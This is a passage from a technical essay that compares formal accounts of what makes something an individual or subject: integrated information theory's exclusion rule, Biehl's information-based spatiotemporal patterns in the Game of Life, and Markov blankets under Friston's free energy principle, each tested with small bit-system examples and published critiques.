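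| Candidate | 2022 measure | 2025 measure | 2025 measure, each bit wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying pair, X alone | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Self-copying pair, both bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping pair, X alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping pair, both bits | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |

With perfectly reliable bits, neither pair now contains a complex. A little noise restores the earlier boundaries, though with lower scores. For a single self-copying bit, the score peaks at about 0.43 ibits when the bit fails roughly a quarter of the time. This is strange for anyone who associates individuality with reliable memory. Mayner and colleagues accept the trade-off and point out that large-scale units such as groups of neurons are unpredictable for several reasons, including noise in their components and fluctuations in their surroundings.

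### One subject where there could be many

Marshall and colleagues simulated eight noisy units to show how exclusion divides a larger system. Strong connections join five of the units in a loop, one unit mainly influences itself, and two mainly influence each other. Weak connections link these groups. Of the 255 possible sets of units, three are complexes: the unit that influences itself (0.49 ibits), the loop of five (0.12 ibits) and the pair (0.06 ibits).

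Many other sets have a positive φₛ, such as three units of the loop or the loop plus one outside unit, but each of these overlaps the loop and has a lower score. As with the earlier ring of three bits, a search that added one unit at a time could miss the loop, because φₛ stays low up to four units and rises substantially only when the fifth closes the loop.

Applied to people, exclusion implies that if a whole brain has the highest φₛ of all the sets that overlap it, then neither half of it is conscious, and neither is a society that includes it. If the connection between the halves weakened enough, each half might have a higher φₛ than the whole, and there would be two subjects. If the members of a society were so tightly linked that the society had a higher φₛ than each of their brains, the society would be one subject and its members would no longer be subjects.

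This need not contradict nested individuality. An ant colony could be an individual in Krakauer's sense, because its state predicts its future, without being conscious. But IIT's supporters often make a stronger claim. Albantakis and colleagues write that overlapping sets with lower scores are excluded from existence, not merely from consciousness. On that view, if single ants are complexes, the colony does not exist as a unit. Biologists who explain a colony's foraging by its size or food stores have little reason to accept this, since their explanations don't depend on whether the colony is conscious.

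Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Integrated information theory* that, under the theory, subjects divide up all of space and time without gaps, since they never overlap and every piece of matter belongs to one. Most of these subjects are "ontological dust", whose experience has almost no content. The visitors to an exoplanet were supposed to be open to finding no individuals, but on this reading they would find subjects everywhere and would have to work out which ones are more than dust.

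### Choosing the level of detail

A brain can be described in terms of regions, neurons or molecules, and in steps of seconds or milliseconds. IIT treats this choice of *grain* as part of the same search and selects the grain that gives the complex its highest φₛ. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) had already extended causal emergence to integrated information, so the selected grain need not be the finest.

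Albantakis and colleagues allow a group of smaller units to count as a single unit only if its own φₛ is higher than that of any set inside it. Without this restriction, one could group unrelated things into units and build a subject from them. The swapping pair could be a single unit in a larger system, because it scores 2 ibits and each of its bits scores 0, but the self-copying pair could not. Unlike a complex, a unit does not have to outscore the sets around it. The theory's units are the permitted ones that maximise the score of the whole complex.

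Mayner and colleagues score a system built from larger units by starting with the smallest units. They discount connections that run outside the candidate system, follow the small units over several steps, average over the background, and combine the results into probabilities for the larger units.

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) applies an earlier version of the theory to a simulated agent that catches or avoids falling blocks. The agent's controller consists of 72 logic gates, but it can also be described as seven elements: two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements that all influence one another. Each motor and hidden element is a box of 10 to 17 gates, and the boxes take one step for every four steps of the gates. Signals inside the boxes run mostly in one direction. Integrated information was higher for the boxes than for the gates.

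The rule settles one of the ambiguities from the earlier swapping-pair example. The pair looks like two independent self-copying bits when recorded only at every second step. A single bit can score at most 1 ibit, and the pair scores 2 ibits when recorded at every step, so IIT picks out the pair and the shorter step.

Integrated information theory can determine how to group units, but not which variables to start with. Suppose the visitors record *X* and *W*, where *W* is *X* XOR *Y*. *W* influences *X*, but *X* does not influence *W*, so the two together score 0. Each alone scores 1 ibit, since *W* keeps its value and *X*, with *W* held fixed, either always keeps its value or always reverses it. The swapping pair, which was one complex, therefore becomes two. Albantakis and colleagues assume that an analysis starts from the smallest units anyone can observe and manipulate. If those units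 are *X* and *Y*, their grain rule excludes the pair *X* and *W*, because *W* would have to include *X*.

### A computer that simulates four gates

A subject's boundary depends on physical connections, so two systems can behave identically and still divide into subjects differently. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* with a network of logic gates and a basic stored-program computer that simulates it. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the network has four gates, *P*, *Q*, *R* and *S*, and the computer has 117.

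The four gates form a single complex. The computer simulating them does everything they do, but as a whole it has a φ of 0. It breaks up into small complexes with trivial causal structure, and these would be the same whichever network it simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, and possibly even the neurons of a brain, without having a person's experience. This contradicts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

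A score of 0 for the whole computer is weak evidence by itself, because a single component that only sends or only receives signals is enough to produce it. The lack of any large complex among the computer's parts is stronger evidence. *Consciousness* (2014) had anticipated this result on the grounds that each component in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs.

According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why conventional computers should not be conscious under IIT, given that the theory considers every subsystem and every level of description. One would expect at least some of these to have a positive score, and some do. Under the theory, these have a minimal existence but do not add up to a subject resembling the one simulated. For that, a computer would need what the agent with 72 gates has: the wiring between its boxes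 matches the wiring of the simpler network, so grouping the gates recovers that network, whereas the wiring of a stored-program computer stays the same when the program changes.

The result is exact for 117 gates that update in discrete steps. Applying it to a modern data centre or to a computer simulating a brain is an extrapolation, because nobody has done the calculation for such machines.

### Can anyone carry out the search?

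The number of sets to score roughly doubles with each added unit, and each set has many possible cuts and grains. The table of transition probabilities also soon becomes too large to write down, because 300 two-state units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ joint states. Exact results therefore come from toy systems. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has calculated the measure for any real physical system, or studied how to find its maximum over all grains.

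A supporter can reply that a definition may be correct even if no one can compute it. A more serious objection, from Barrett and colleagues, is that the measure is not always defined. It requires the probability of the next state given the present state alone. As we saw with the four-state chain, merging states can create memory, so that this probability also depends on earlier states. IIT has to compare all grains, and one grain with memory is enough to leave the comparison without an answer. Assuming that all histories are equally likely does not always help, because for some systems the result never converges as the histories get longer.

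The procedure also gives equal weight to every state, which is impossible for a quantity such as voltage that varies continuously without fixed limits. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the theory may have to be rewritten in terms of continuous fields, as in fundamental physics, and made to depend only on a system's present configuration.

The experiments that supporters cite don't test the boundary rule either. In the best-known ones, researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response. The response is more varied and widespread in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, and doctors have used a measure of it called the *perturbational complexity index* to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call the index a proxy for integrated information, not an approximation, because nobody can say how far it is from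 the true value. Researchers also choose the brain as the system before they calculate the index, so it can't show that the conscious system is the whole brain rather than half of it.

The INTREPID research consortium has planned another experiment, which tests a more distinctive part of IIT. The theory's scores depend on what units could do, so a neuron can contribute to an experience while it is silent, but not if it is disabled. The experiment tests whether disabling neurons that are already inactive changes what people or animals experience. A positive result would support IIT's causal approach, but not its rule for boundaries.

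### Ties, and changes outside the subject

If an experience is identical to a physical structure, there should be only one correct answer about which structure it is. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that an earlier version of IIT failed this requirement. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) had found one reason: several probability distributions could tie for the same role in the calculation, and a system's total integrated information could depend on which one the researcher picked. The 2022 version settles many such ties by taking the option with the higher φₛ, but this does not work when two overlapping candidates have equal φₛ.

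Three bits are enough to produce such a tie. Let *A* and *C* each copy *B*, let *B* become *A* XOR *C*, and let all three be 0. With *C* held fixed, *A* and *B* swap values and score 2 ibits, as do *B* and *C* with *A* held fixed. All three together score only 0.5 ibits, partly because two different past states could have led to the present one. Marshall and colleagues say that tied candidates exclude each other and the search then moves to the next best. The search therefore selects all three bits, despite their lower score. This fits badly with the principle supporters use to justify exclusion, that what exists is what exists the most.

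Exact ties are probably rare outside such simple examples, since the slightest noise breaks them. But the way they break illustrates another objection, which is that a change outside a system can decide whether it is a subject. If *C* becomes slightly less reliable at copying *B*, the pair of *A* and *B* has the highest score and forms a subject by itself, although neither bit nor the connections between them have changed. If *A* becomes less reliable instead, the pair of *B* and *C* has the highest score. Similarly, new connections between a brain and something far away could create a larger set with a higher score, and the brain would stop being a subject without any change inside it.

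In 2019 the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that this conflicts with another of IIT's starting points, that an experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that existing for itself means not depending on an outside observer's point of view, so outside matter can still have an effect. Their reply removes the formal contradiction, but it remains odd that a person's consciousness could end because of a connection that had not yet changed the state of a single neuron.

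### Does experience support exclusion?

Albantakis and colleagues base exclusion on introspection. Someone who wakes up in a bedroom sees the whole scene in front of her, not just its left side, and does not see the wall behind her head. They hold that every conceivable experience is definite in this way. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but say it is arguably the only one of IIT's starting points that is not obvious from introspection.

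Introspection reveals the contents of one experience but not how many others there are. If some large part of the woman's brain had an experience of just the left side of the room, she would have no way of noticing, and her own experience would be as definite as before. Exclusion therefore needs support from elsewhere, and the best argument for it may be economy, since a theory should not put billions of subjects in one head.

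Researchers can also keep much of the theory without exclusion. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *strong* IIT, which identifies experiences with the structures it defines, from *weak* IIT, in which researchers look for measures of brain activity that help explain and predict differences in consciousness. Under weak IIT, overlapping sets can all have integrated information, much as nested individuals can all predict themselves. But a high score no longer makes something a subject, so weak IIT gives no way to determine which of the overlapping sets is having the experience.

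## Can an individual be a pattern rather than a fixed set of variables?

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Each cell of its grid is black or white. At each step, a white cell turns black if exactly three of its eight neighbours are black, and a black cell stays black only if two or three of them are. Five black cells in the right arrangement form a *glider*. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal, and it keeps moving in that direction until it runs into other black cells.

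A glider looks like one moving object, but no fixed set of cells makes up that object, because the glider soon leaves every cell it started on. This is a problem for Krakauer and colleagues, whose candidate individuals are selections of microvariables (here, cells). An alternative is to look for *spatiotemporal patterns*, which are particular values of particular variables at particular times. A glider is then a list of facts such as "this cell is black at step 5, and that one is white at step 6".

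### Three things a definition should allow

If we know that some agents do a certain thing, Biehl argues, a definition of individuals must not make that thing impossible. From gliders and more lifelike simulations, such as spots that travel through a mixture of reacting chemicals, he derives three requirements:

- An individual can have parts in several places and at several times.
- It can move from one set of variables to another and remain the same individual.
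- It can occur in one history of a system and not in another, or occur there with different values or on different variables.

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani illustrate the second requirement with a bacterium in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*. Suppose a simulation of the biosphere tracks every particle. If we follow the particles that make up a bacterium today, its metabolism will soon turn them into waste in the surrounding water. If the simulation instead records what happens at each point in space, the bacterium can swim away from the points we are watching.

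Choosing a new set of variables at every time step would solve this, and Krakauer and colleagues' method can do that. But the method can't meet the third requirement, because mutual information is an average over all the histories a system could have. The method therefore has to use the same variables at step 5 for every history, even though one history may have a glider in the top left corner then, another may have one in the bottom right, and a third may have none.

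Outside simulations, the third requirement is harder to support than the other two, because nobody can observe a second history of the biosphere. Biehl appeals to the symmetry of physical laws. If two identical aquariums hold different fish, either fish could have been where the other is. Biehl and colleagues also concede that some change of variables might let us follow an organism using a fixed set of them. Biehl later gave a reason to doubt that this would work in general. Suppose one object passes through a cell in one history, and a second object stays in that cell in another. Renaming the cells to keep the first object still would make the second one move.

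*Perdurantism* is the philosophical view that objects have parts in time as well as in space. On this view, a glider at step 5 is one stage of an object that extends through time. On the opposing view, *endurantism*, objects have only spatial parts, and the whole object persists from one moment to the next.

*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) proves that patterns can't express every fact about a history. With two bits, "*X* is 1" is a pattern, and so is "*X* and *Y* are both 0". "*X* and *Y* are equal" is not, because it allows two combinations of values without fixing either bit. The choice of microvariables therefore still matters, since the parity of the two bits, which passed the test for closure, is a candidate only if somebody has recorded it as a variable of its own.

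### Earlier ways of finding gliders

Cosma Shalizi and colleagues (2006) and Joseph Lizier and colleagues (2008) published filters that reveal gliders without needing a description of them. As Biehl explains, such a filter takes a complete history of a cellular automaton and gives every cell a value at every step. Shalizi's group bases the value on the causal state of the cell's past, and Lizier's group on local measures of how information is stored and transferred. Gliders stand out from the background in the filtered history.

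The filters don't identify which highlighted cells belong to the same object. This hardly matters while a glider travels alone, but when two gliders collide and a third comes out, the third might be a new object or one of the first two, changed by absorbing the other. The filtered history looks the same in both cases. We could count all cells above some threshold as one object, but this would often merge everything the filter highlights. The filters were built to study computation in these systems, not to settle identity over time.

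David Balduzzi's *emergent coarse-graining*, from 2011, comes closer. It takes one history and groups cells from different places and times into units. Roughly, a unit must carry more information about the units it connects to than it would if we broke it into smaller pieces, and the method chooses the grouping for which this excess is greatest. Since a unit can extend through time, we don't have to match up its stages afterwards. But Biehl and colleagues point out that, because the units depend on their connections to everything else, a pattern that occurs in two histories could be an individual in only one of them.

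In work published in 2014, Randall Beer instead derived the glider's boundary from its organisation. He sorted the ways a cell can get its next state into five classes of local process, and drew a network linking these processes to the black and white cells they depend on and produce. If the same relations recur at a later step, the pattern has *organisational closure*. The boundary then consists of the surrounding cells whose values must be fixed for the relations to recur. For the glider, this adds a layer of white cells around the black ones, because a stray black cell there could disrupt the shape.

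Beer's account meets all three requirements, but under it, a glider that recovers a few steps after a disturbance is strictly a different individual, because closure lapsed. Beer considered two remedies. One is to require only the potential for closure, but a series of disturbances could then take a pattern further and further from the organisation that defined it. The other is to accept any continuing closure, in which case a *blinker* (a row of three black cells that flips between horizontal and vertical) could turn into a glider and still be the same individual.

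### A score for patterns

Biehl and colleagues start from the idea that every part of an individual makes every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble rarely exists without the other half, and if there is a soap bubble now, there will probably be one nearby a moment later. A human arm makes the rest of a body much more likely, but has almost no bearing on whether there is a rock next to it.

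To measure this for a pattern *x*, they divide it into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

specific local integration = log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₖ)) ]

The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than independent parts would, and negative if less often. It depends on how we divide the pattern, so Biehl and colleagues try every partition and take the lowest result, which they call *complete local integration*. A pattern is an *entity* if this lowest result is above 0. The result can be above 0 for every division into two parts but not for a division into three, so testing only two-way divisions is not enough.

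Suppose a bit keeps its value nine times in ten. The pattern "1 now and 1 next" has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the two moments were independent, so it scores 0.85 bits. The pattern "1 now and 0 next" has a probability of 0.05 and scores −2.32 bits. By this definition, only the first pattern is an entity, so the bit does not survive a flip. The average score of all four possible patterns, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.53 bits, which is the bit's self-prediction, A*. Krakauer and colleagues' measure therefore describes the bit's usual behavior, while a pattern's score applies to a single occasion.

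The stages of an entity need not resemble one another. If a binary variable flips at every step, the pattern "1 now and 0 next" has a probability of ½ and scores 1 bit. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes could therefore be one entity. This is an advantage over Beer's criterion, which requires the same organisation to recur.

### Two values that change places

In the self-copying pair, the pattern "*X* is 1 now and next" has probability ½, as does each of its parts, so it scores 1 bit. Adding "*Y* is 1 now and next" gives a pattern with probability ¼. If we cut this pattern into its *X* and *Y* parts, the product of their probabilities is also ¼, so the score is 0. The method keeps unrelated bits apart without any penalty for size.

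In the swapping pair, *X* now tells us nothing about *X* next, but it determines *Y* next. The entities therefore run diagonally from one bit to the other:

| Pattern, with every listed value equal to 1 | Self-copying pair | Swapping pair |
|---|---|---|
| X now, X next | 1 | 0 |
| X now, Y next | 0 | 1 |
| Y now, X next | 0 | 1 |
| Y now, Y next | 1 | 0 |
| X and Y, now and next | 0 | 0 |

So this method finds two travelling individuals in the swapping pair, whereas the excess of the whole over its parts found one individual made of both bits. The swapping pair is like two people who keep exchanging coins. The excess picks out the pair of people, since we need to know what both are holding to predict what either will hold next, while the patterns pick out the coins. Anyone who accepts that a glider is an individual has a good reason to accept the two travelling values as individuals too,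 because a glider is also a set of values that passes from cell to cell.

Earlier we saw that no recoding can turn the swapping pair into two bits that evolve independently. That argument assumed the same recoding at every step, but treating individuals as patterns lets the recoding change from step to step. It also gives a more stable answer when the time step changes. If we record the pair only at every second step, each coin seems to stay with one person, but we still find two coins.

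Under the XOR rule, for which A* was 0 and A was 1 bit, the entity has to include part of what we had called the environment. Suppose *S* is 1, *E* is 1 and the next *S* is 0. Any two of these values are independent, so no pair forms an entity. But all three together have a probability of ¼, compared with ⅛ if they were independent, and every way of dividing them into parts scores 1 bit, so the three together form an entity.

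Redundancy is not a problem here, although it made a majority-rule trio score badly on several other measures. If three bits always start equal, the pattern "all three are 1, now and next" has a probability of ½, and so does each of its parts. The lowest score over all partitions is 1 bit, so the trio is an entity.

The same calculation also counts two self-copying bits as one entity if they start equal, even though they never interact. Knowing either bit's value is enough to know the other's, so together they also score 1 bit. Bourrat's objection to A* applies here too, because Biehl and colleagues measure how often things occur together, and a shared past can produce the same correlations as an interaction.

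Like A*, the score depends on the starting distribution, and it is 0 for a self-copying bit that always starts at 0. Biehl and colleagues prove that a pattern with probability *q*, divided into *k* parts, can score at most −(k − 1) log₂ q. It reaches this limit when each part occurs only as part of the whole. A pattern divided into two parts can score at most 1 bit if it occurs in half of all histories, but almost 20 bits if it occurs in a millionth of them, so a high score may reflect rarity as well as cohesion.

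### Cutting up a whole history

We can also find entities by treating everything that happened in a history as one large pattern and looking for the best places to cut it. Biehl and colleagues prove that this leads to the same entities as testing patterns one at a time, a result they call the *disintegration theorem*.

It works because the scores add up. When we cut one part of a divided history further, the score of the whole division changes by exactly the score of that cut. Every cut of an entity scores above 0, so cutting an entity always raises the total. A part that is not an entity can be cut in some way that lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, unless it is a single value, which can't be cut.

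Suppose we keep only the divisions of a history that we can't refine without raising the score. Every part of these divisions must be an entity or a single value, because otherwise we could cut it further without raising the score. Conversely, every entity in the history appears in at least one of these divisions. If we keep the entity whole and separate everything else into single values, the only cut left is through the entity, which would raise the score.

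Suppose both bits of the swapping pair are 1 now and at the next step. The undivided history scores 0, and so does its division into two diagonals. Cutting either diagonal adds 1 bit, so the two diagonals are the finest division with a score of 0.

Biehl and colleagues also interpret this in terms of codes, where more probable messages get shorter codewords. If a history has to be described as if its parts were independent, the lowest-scoring divisions allow the shortest description of that particular history, and the finest of these use as many parts as possible. Biehl and colleagues speculate that people may divide the past into objects for a similar reason, since they refer to what happened more often than to what might have happened.

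The theorem makes the definition less arbitrary, but both routes use the same probabilities and the same logarithm, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the entities correspond to anything a biologist would recognise. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no formal problem to which these entities are the best solution, and that without one, the entities may still be artefacts of a badly conceived approach.

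### Overlapping entities

Biehl and colleagues worked out every entity in two small systems. The first is the self-copying pair followed over three time steps, which gives six variables and 203 partitions. Each possible history contains eight entities of more than one value. Four belong to *X*, one made up of its values at all three steps and three made up of its values at two of them. The other four belong to *Y*, so no entity includes both bits.

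All eight score exactly 1 bit, so the score does not rank the complete three-step history of *X* above a fragment of it. One of the fragments even has a gap, with *X* present at the first and third steps and missing from the second. Biehl and colleagues suggest that entities inside entities might resemble the cells of an animal, but warn that their examples are far too simple to support this. A fragment seems closer to half an organism than to a cell. The soap bubble has the same problem. Half-bubbles hardly ever exist by themselves, but the pattern of a bubble's left half occurs wherever the whole bubble does, and the parts of that half make one another more probable, so the half seems likely to count as an entity too.

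One way to choose, suggested by the disintegration theorem, is to use only the lowest-scoring division of the history. Biehl mentions this option but does not adopt it. For the self-copying pair, it gives the complete histories of *X* and *Y* and none of the fragments.

The second system shows why this rule is fragile. At each step, both bits keep their values with probability 0.97, and the pair jumps to each of the other three joint states with probability 0.01. All 64 histories are now possible. In the history where nothing changes, Biehl and colleagues found the same eight entities as before, along with new ones whose scores were less than a tenth as high. Some of the new entities include both bits at once, and others move from one bit to the other. Histories in which a bit flips contain a different set of entities.

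The noise causes these additions because it sometimes flips both bits together, which makes them very slightly correlated. In the history where nothing changes, separating *X* from *Y* scores about 0.03 bits. That is tiny compared with the score of nearly 1 bit for *X* alone, but it is above 0, so both bits together count as an entity. It also makes the undivided history the lowest-scoring division, so the rule that gave two individuals in the perfect system gives one here, even though the noise leaves the bits almost independent. We could ignore scores below some threshold, but someone would have to choose it.

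### Has anyone found a glider this way?

In their 2016 paper, Biehl and colleagues tried an early version of the method on the Game of Life. They used a 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrap around, started it from all possible states with equal probability, and examined steps 8 to 10. Testing every partition would have taken too much computation, so they calculated the score only for the finest one, in which every cell at every step is a separate part. A positive score for this partition is necessary but not sufficient for something to be an entity.

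A completely white grid scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring grids scored over 80. Biehl and colleagues then searched one history with a moving shape for the best pattern that fixed 14 of the 16 cells at each step. It scored 54.4, and its cells changed from step to step, which meets the second requirement. They then moved the starting state down by one cell. The same pattern, also moved down by one cell, again scored 54.4, while a pattern on the original cells scored 39.8.

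These results show that patterns can follow something across the grid, but they are weak evidence that the score identifies individuals. The cells of the lowest-scoring pattern also changed from step to step. The match after moving the starting state was guaranteed because the grid wraps around and every cell follows the same rule. A pattern that covers 14 of 16 cells fills nearly the whole grid and looks nothing like a glider with a boundary. Biehl and colleagues had hoped to recover well-known shapes such as the blinker, and they call the experiments inconclusive.

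The method also has not settled what happens when gliders collide. The 2017 paper includes pictures of a collision with the gliders marked as separate patterns, but Biehl and colleagues drew the divisions by hand to explain the idea. They claim only that their criterion could in principle distinguish one glider absorbing another from two gliders producing a third.

The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. Three steps of a 7 × 7 grid involve 147 variables, and Biehl and colleagues estimate that storing the probability of every conceivable history would take about 10³⁰ petabytes. The Game of Life needs less than that because its rule is deterministic, so each history follows from its starting state, and a 7 × 7 grid has about 560 trillion of those. But the number of partitions to test still grows faster than exponentially with the size of the pattern. Biehl and colleagues doubt that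 anyone will manage exact calculations for reasonably large systems, and consider mathematical proofs more promising.

The case for patterns does not depend on this score. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines action and perception separately from the choice of which patterns count as individuals. One could use Beer's organisational closure to make that choice instead, and the definitions would still apply.

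## Does a statistical separation between inside and outside mark a boundary?

Biehl and his colleagues looked for parts that make one another more probable. Another approach is to look for whatever separates an inside from an outside. A cell's chemistry responds to the sugar in the water around it, but only through the membrane. Someone who knew exactly what the membrane was doing would learn nothing more about the interior by testing the water.

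Statisticians call a set of variables with this property a *Markov blanket*, a term that Judea Pearl introduced for networks of probabilities. Let *S* now stand for the inside alone, *E* for the outside, and *B* for the variables between them. *B* is a blanket if

I(S; E | B) = 0

In a network of causes without loops, the smallest blanket around a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) sets out. The other causes are included for the same reason that the lamp linked two coins. Once we know whether the lamp is lit, we can learn about one coin by looking at the other.

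### Five bits in a row

Suppose a coin toss sets the first of five bits, and each of the others copies the one before it, with an error one time in ten. The first and last bits share about 0.12 bits of information. Once we know the third bit, they share none, so the third bit is a blanket between them. The second and fourth bits are also blankets, as is any combination of the three middle bits. That makes seven blankets in total, and nothing in the definition makes one of them the edge of an individual.

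Larger systems have many more Markov blankets. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. They conclude that a blanket shows only one of the possible ways to divide a system in two.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role. In *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013), he argues that they are almost inevitable wherever forces have a short range, because distant things can then affect each other only through whatever lies between them. He divides the blanket into *sensory* and *active* states, according to which side can influence them directly:

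| States | Respond directly to | In Friston's example of a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External | external, sensory and active states | the surroundings |
| Sensory | external, sensory and active states | the surface membrane |
| Active | sensory, active and internal states | filaments under the membrane |
| Internal | sensory, active and internal states | the interior |

According to Friston's *free energy principle*, if a system has such a blanket and settles into a stable long-run pattern, its internal states will appear to infer what is happening outside, and its active states will appear to keep the system intact. ("Free energy" here is a statistical measure of how badly a set of beliefs accounts for sensory input.) If this is right, a blanket is more than a convenient place to draw a boundary, because whatever it encloses will behave in a lifelike way.

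### A simulated soup

To support the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" and looked for a blanket in it:

1. He created 128 particles. Each has a position, a velocity and three chemical states that fluctuate chaotically at the particle's own rate.
2. Each particle's chemistry responds to the average chemistry of the particles within a distance of 1. Particles repel each other strongly at close range, and those with similar chemistry also attract each other weakly. A pull towards the centre keeps the soup together.
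3. He picked a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the chemistry of others.
4. He ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds and recorded which particles influenced which at any time in the last 256. This gives a table of connections, *A*.
5. From it he calculated M = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, which links each particle to its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.
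6. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of *M*) scores each particle by how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. Friston called the eight highest-scoring particles internal.
7. The other particles that *M* links to these eight form the blanket. Those that external particles influence are sensory, and the rest are active.

The eight internal particles lay close together, surrounded by their blanket, in which the active particles supported the sensory ones. Friston compares this arrangement to a cell whose skeleton supports its membrane. Since 82 particles were external, the blanket must have contained 38.

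He then tested whether the internal particles carried information about the outside. He used their chemistry to predict the movements of the 82 external particles, then repeated the analysis with the external record reversed in time. Five external particles were predicted better in the original record than any were in the reversed one. The predictions used chemical activity from up to 16 seconds after each movement as well as before it, so they show an association rather than an ability to forecast the movements. In a second test, he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. In each case the structure broke up, which he took as evidence that the particles had been maintaining it.

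Neither test checks whether the inside and outside become independent once the blanket's state is known. The break-up also has a simpler explanation. The particles that Friston silenced at the start all ended up at the edge of the soup, so silencing any group of particles might make them drift outwards, whether or not they belong to a blanket.

The procedure also always picks out an individual, even if there is none, because some eight particles will always have the highest scores. Friston chose the number eight himself. He acknowledges that a system can have many blankets. For example, an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs and cells. He conjectures that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning those that vary least, but adds that low entropy can't be enough to distinguish them, because a petrified stone has it too.

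### Independence at one moment

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that papers on the principle use two definitions of a blanket. One rules out direct influence between the inside and the outside. The other requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent once the blanket's present state is known. Two small examples show that neither definition implies the other.

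In the swapping pair, *X* and *Y* are independent at every instant, so by the second definition they are perfectly separate with nothing between them, even though they exchange values at every step.

For the opposite case, let a fresh coin toss set *B* at every step, and let *S* and *E* each copy *B* one step late. *S* and *E* never influence each other directly, but they are always equal, and both are independent of the present value of *B*, so I(S; E | B) is 1 bit.

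Biehl and colleagues proved that a lack of direct interaction between inside and outside doesn't guarantee statistical separation, or the reverse. They used systems of four noisy variables that settle into a single steady state, so the result doesn't depend on how the system starts. In one system, the inside and outside never interact directly, but the paper's figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between them after accounting for the blanket. In another, the inside and outside interact directly but are exactly independent given the blanket.

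They also found errors in the step from blankets to inference. Internal states that meet Friston's conditions can be arbitrarily far from encoding correct beliefs about the outside. Later papers added an assumption about how the four groups of states circulate, but combined with the original pattern of influences, it prevents sensory states from directly affecting internal states, which makes the name "sensory" hard to justify. Biehl and colleagues add that these problems do not show that the general idea is worthless.

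Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in 2021, and supporters have since narrowed some of the claims. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) write in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that, according to newer work, a blanket follows from the pattern of influences only if certain circulating flows are absent, and the interpretation as inference holds only on average.

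### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera and colleagues found that the conditions hold for only a very narrow range of parameters in the simplest suitable systems, in which noisy variables influence one another weakly and in proportion to their values. In a loop of perception and action, effects keep travelling between inside and outside, which creates correlations that the blanket's present state does not account for. The systems that met the conditions needed a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. This is a serious problem for a principle meant to explain life, though the calculations cover only linear systems. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger or nonlinear interactions to make a blanket harder to find, but they do not prove it.

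Supporters conceded part of this. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that some of the derivations are largely correct but denies that they are fatal. He conjectures that the principle will work if it concerns whole paths through time instead of states at one moment. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, say the critique improved their understanding, but argue that it misinterprets how free energy relates to the improbability of a state. Beck and Ramstead later wrote that the steady-state version applies only to a rather particular class of objects, which interact sparsely or weakly with their surroundings.

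Considering paths resolves both small examples. If we know every past value of *B*, the two bits that copy it no longer share any information. In the swapping pair, two successive values of *X* give 2 bits of information about the values of *Y* at the same two times, compared with none in the self-copying pair. But using paths does not reduce the number of blankets. Beck and Ramstead note that allowing blankets to change over time greatly increases it.

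### A modelling tool or a physical edge?

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) criticizes how researchers use Markov blankets. It distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning about a model, from the blankets of the free energy principle. In a summary, co-author Baltieri (2021) explains that the second use seems to treat the blanket as a real boundary between an agent and its environment.

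In the chain of five bits, the smallest blanket around the third bit consists of the second and fourth. If the visitors to an exoplanet never measured those two, the blanket in their model would consist of the first and fifth. The physical chain is the same in both cases, so anyone who claims that the blanket is the third bit's real edge needs a reason to prefer one model.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that drawing conclusions about reality from a tool is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two uses. That is reasonable, since we may learn something about a membrane from a well-tested model, but we still need evidence from outside the model. Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), stresses the difference between observing a system and intervening in it,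 and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

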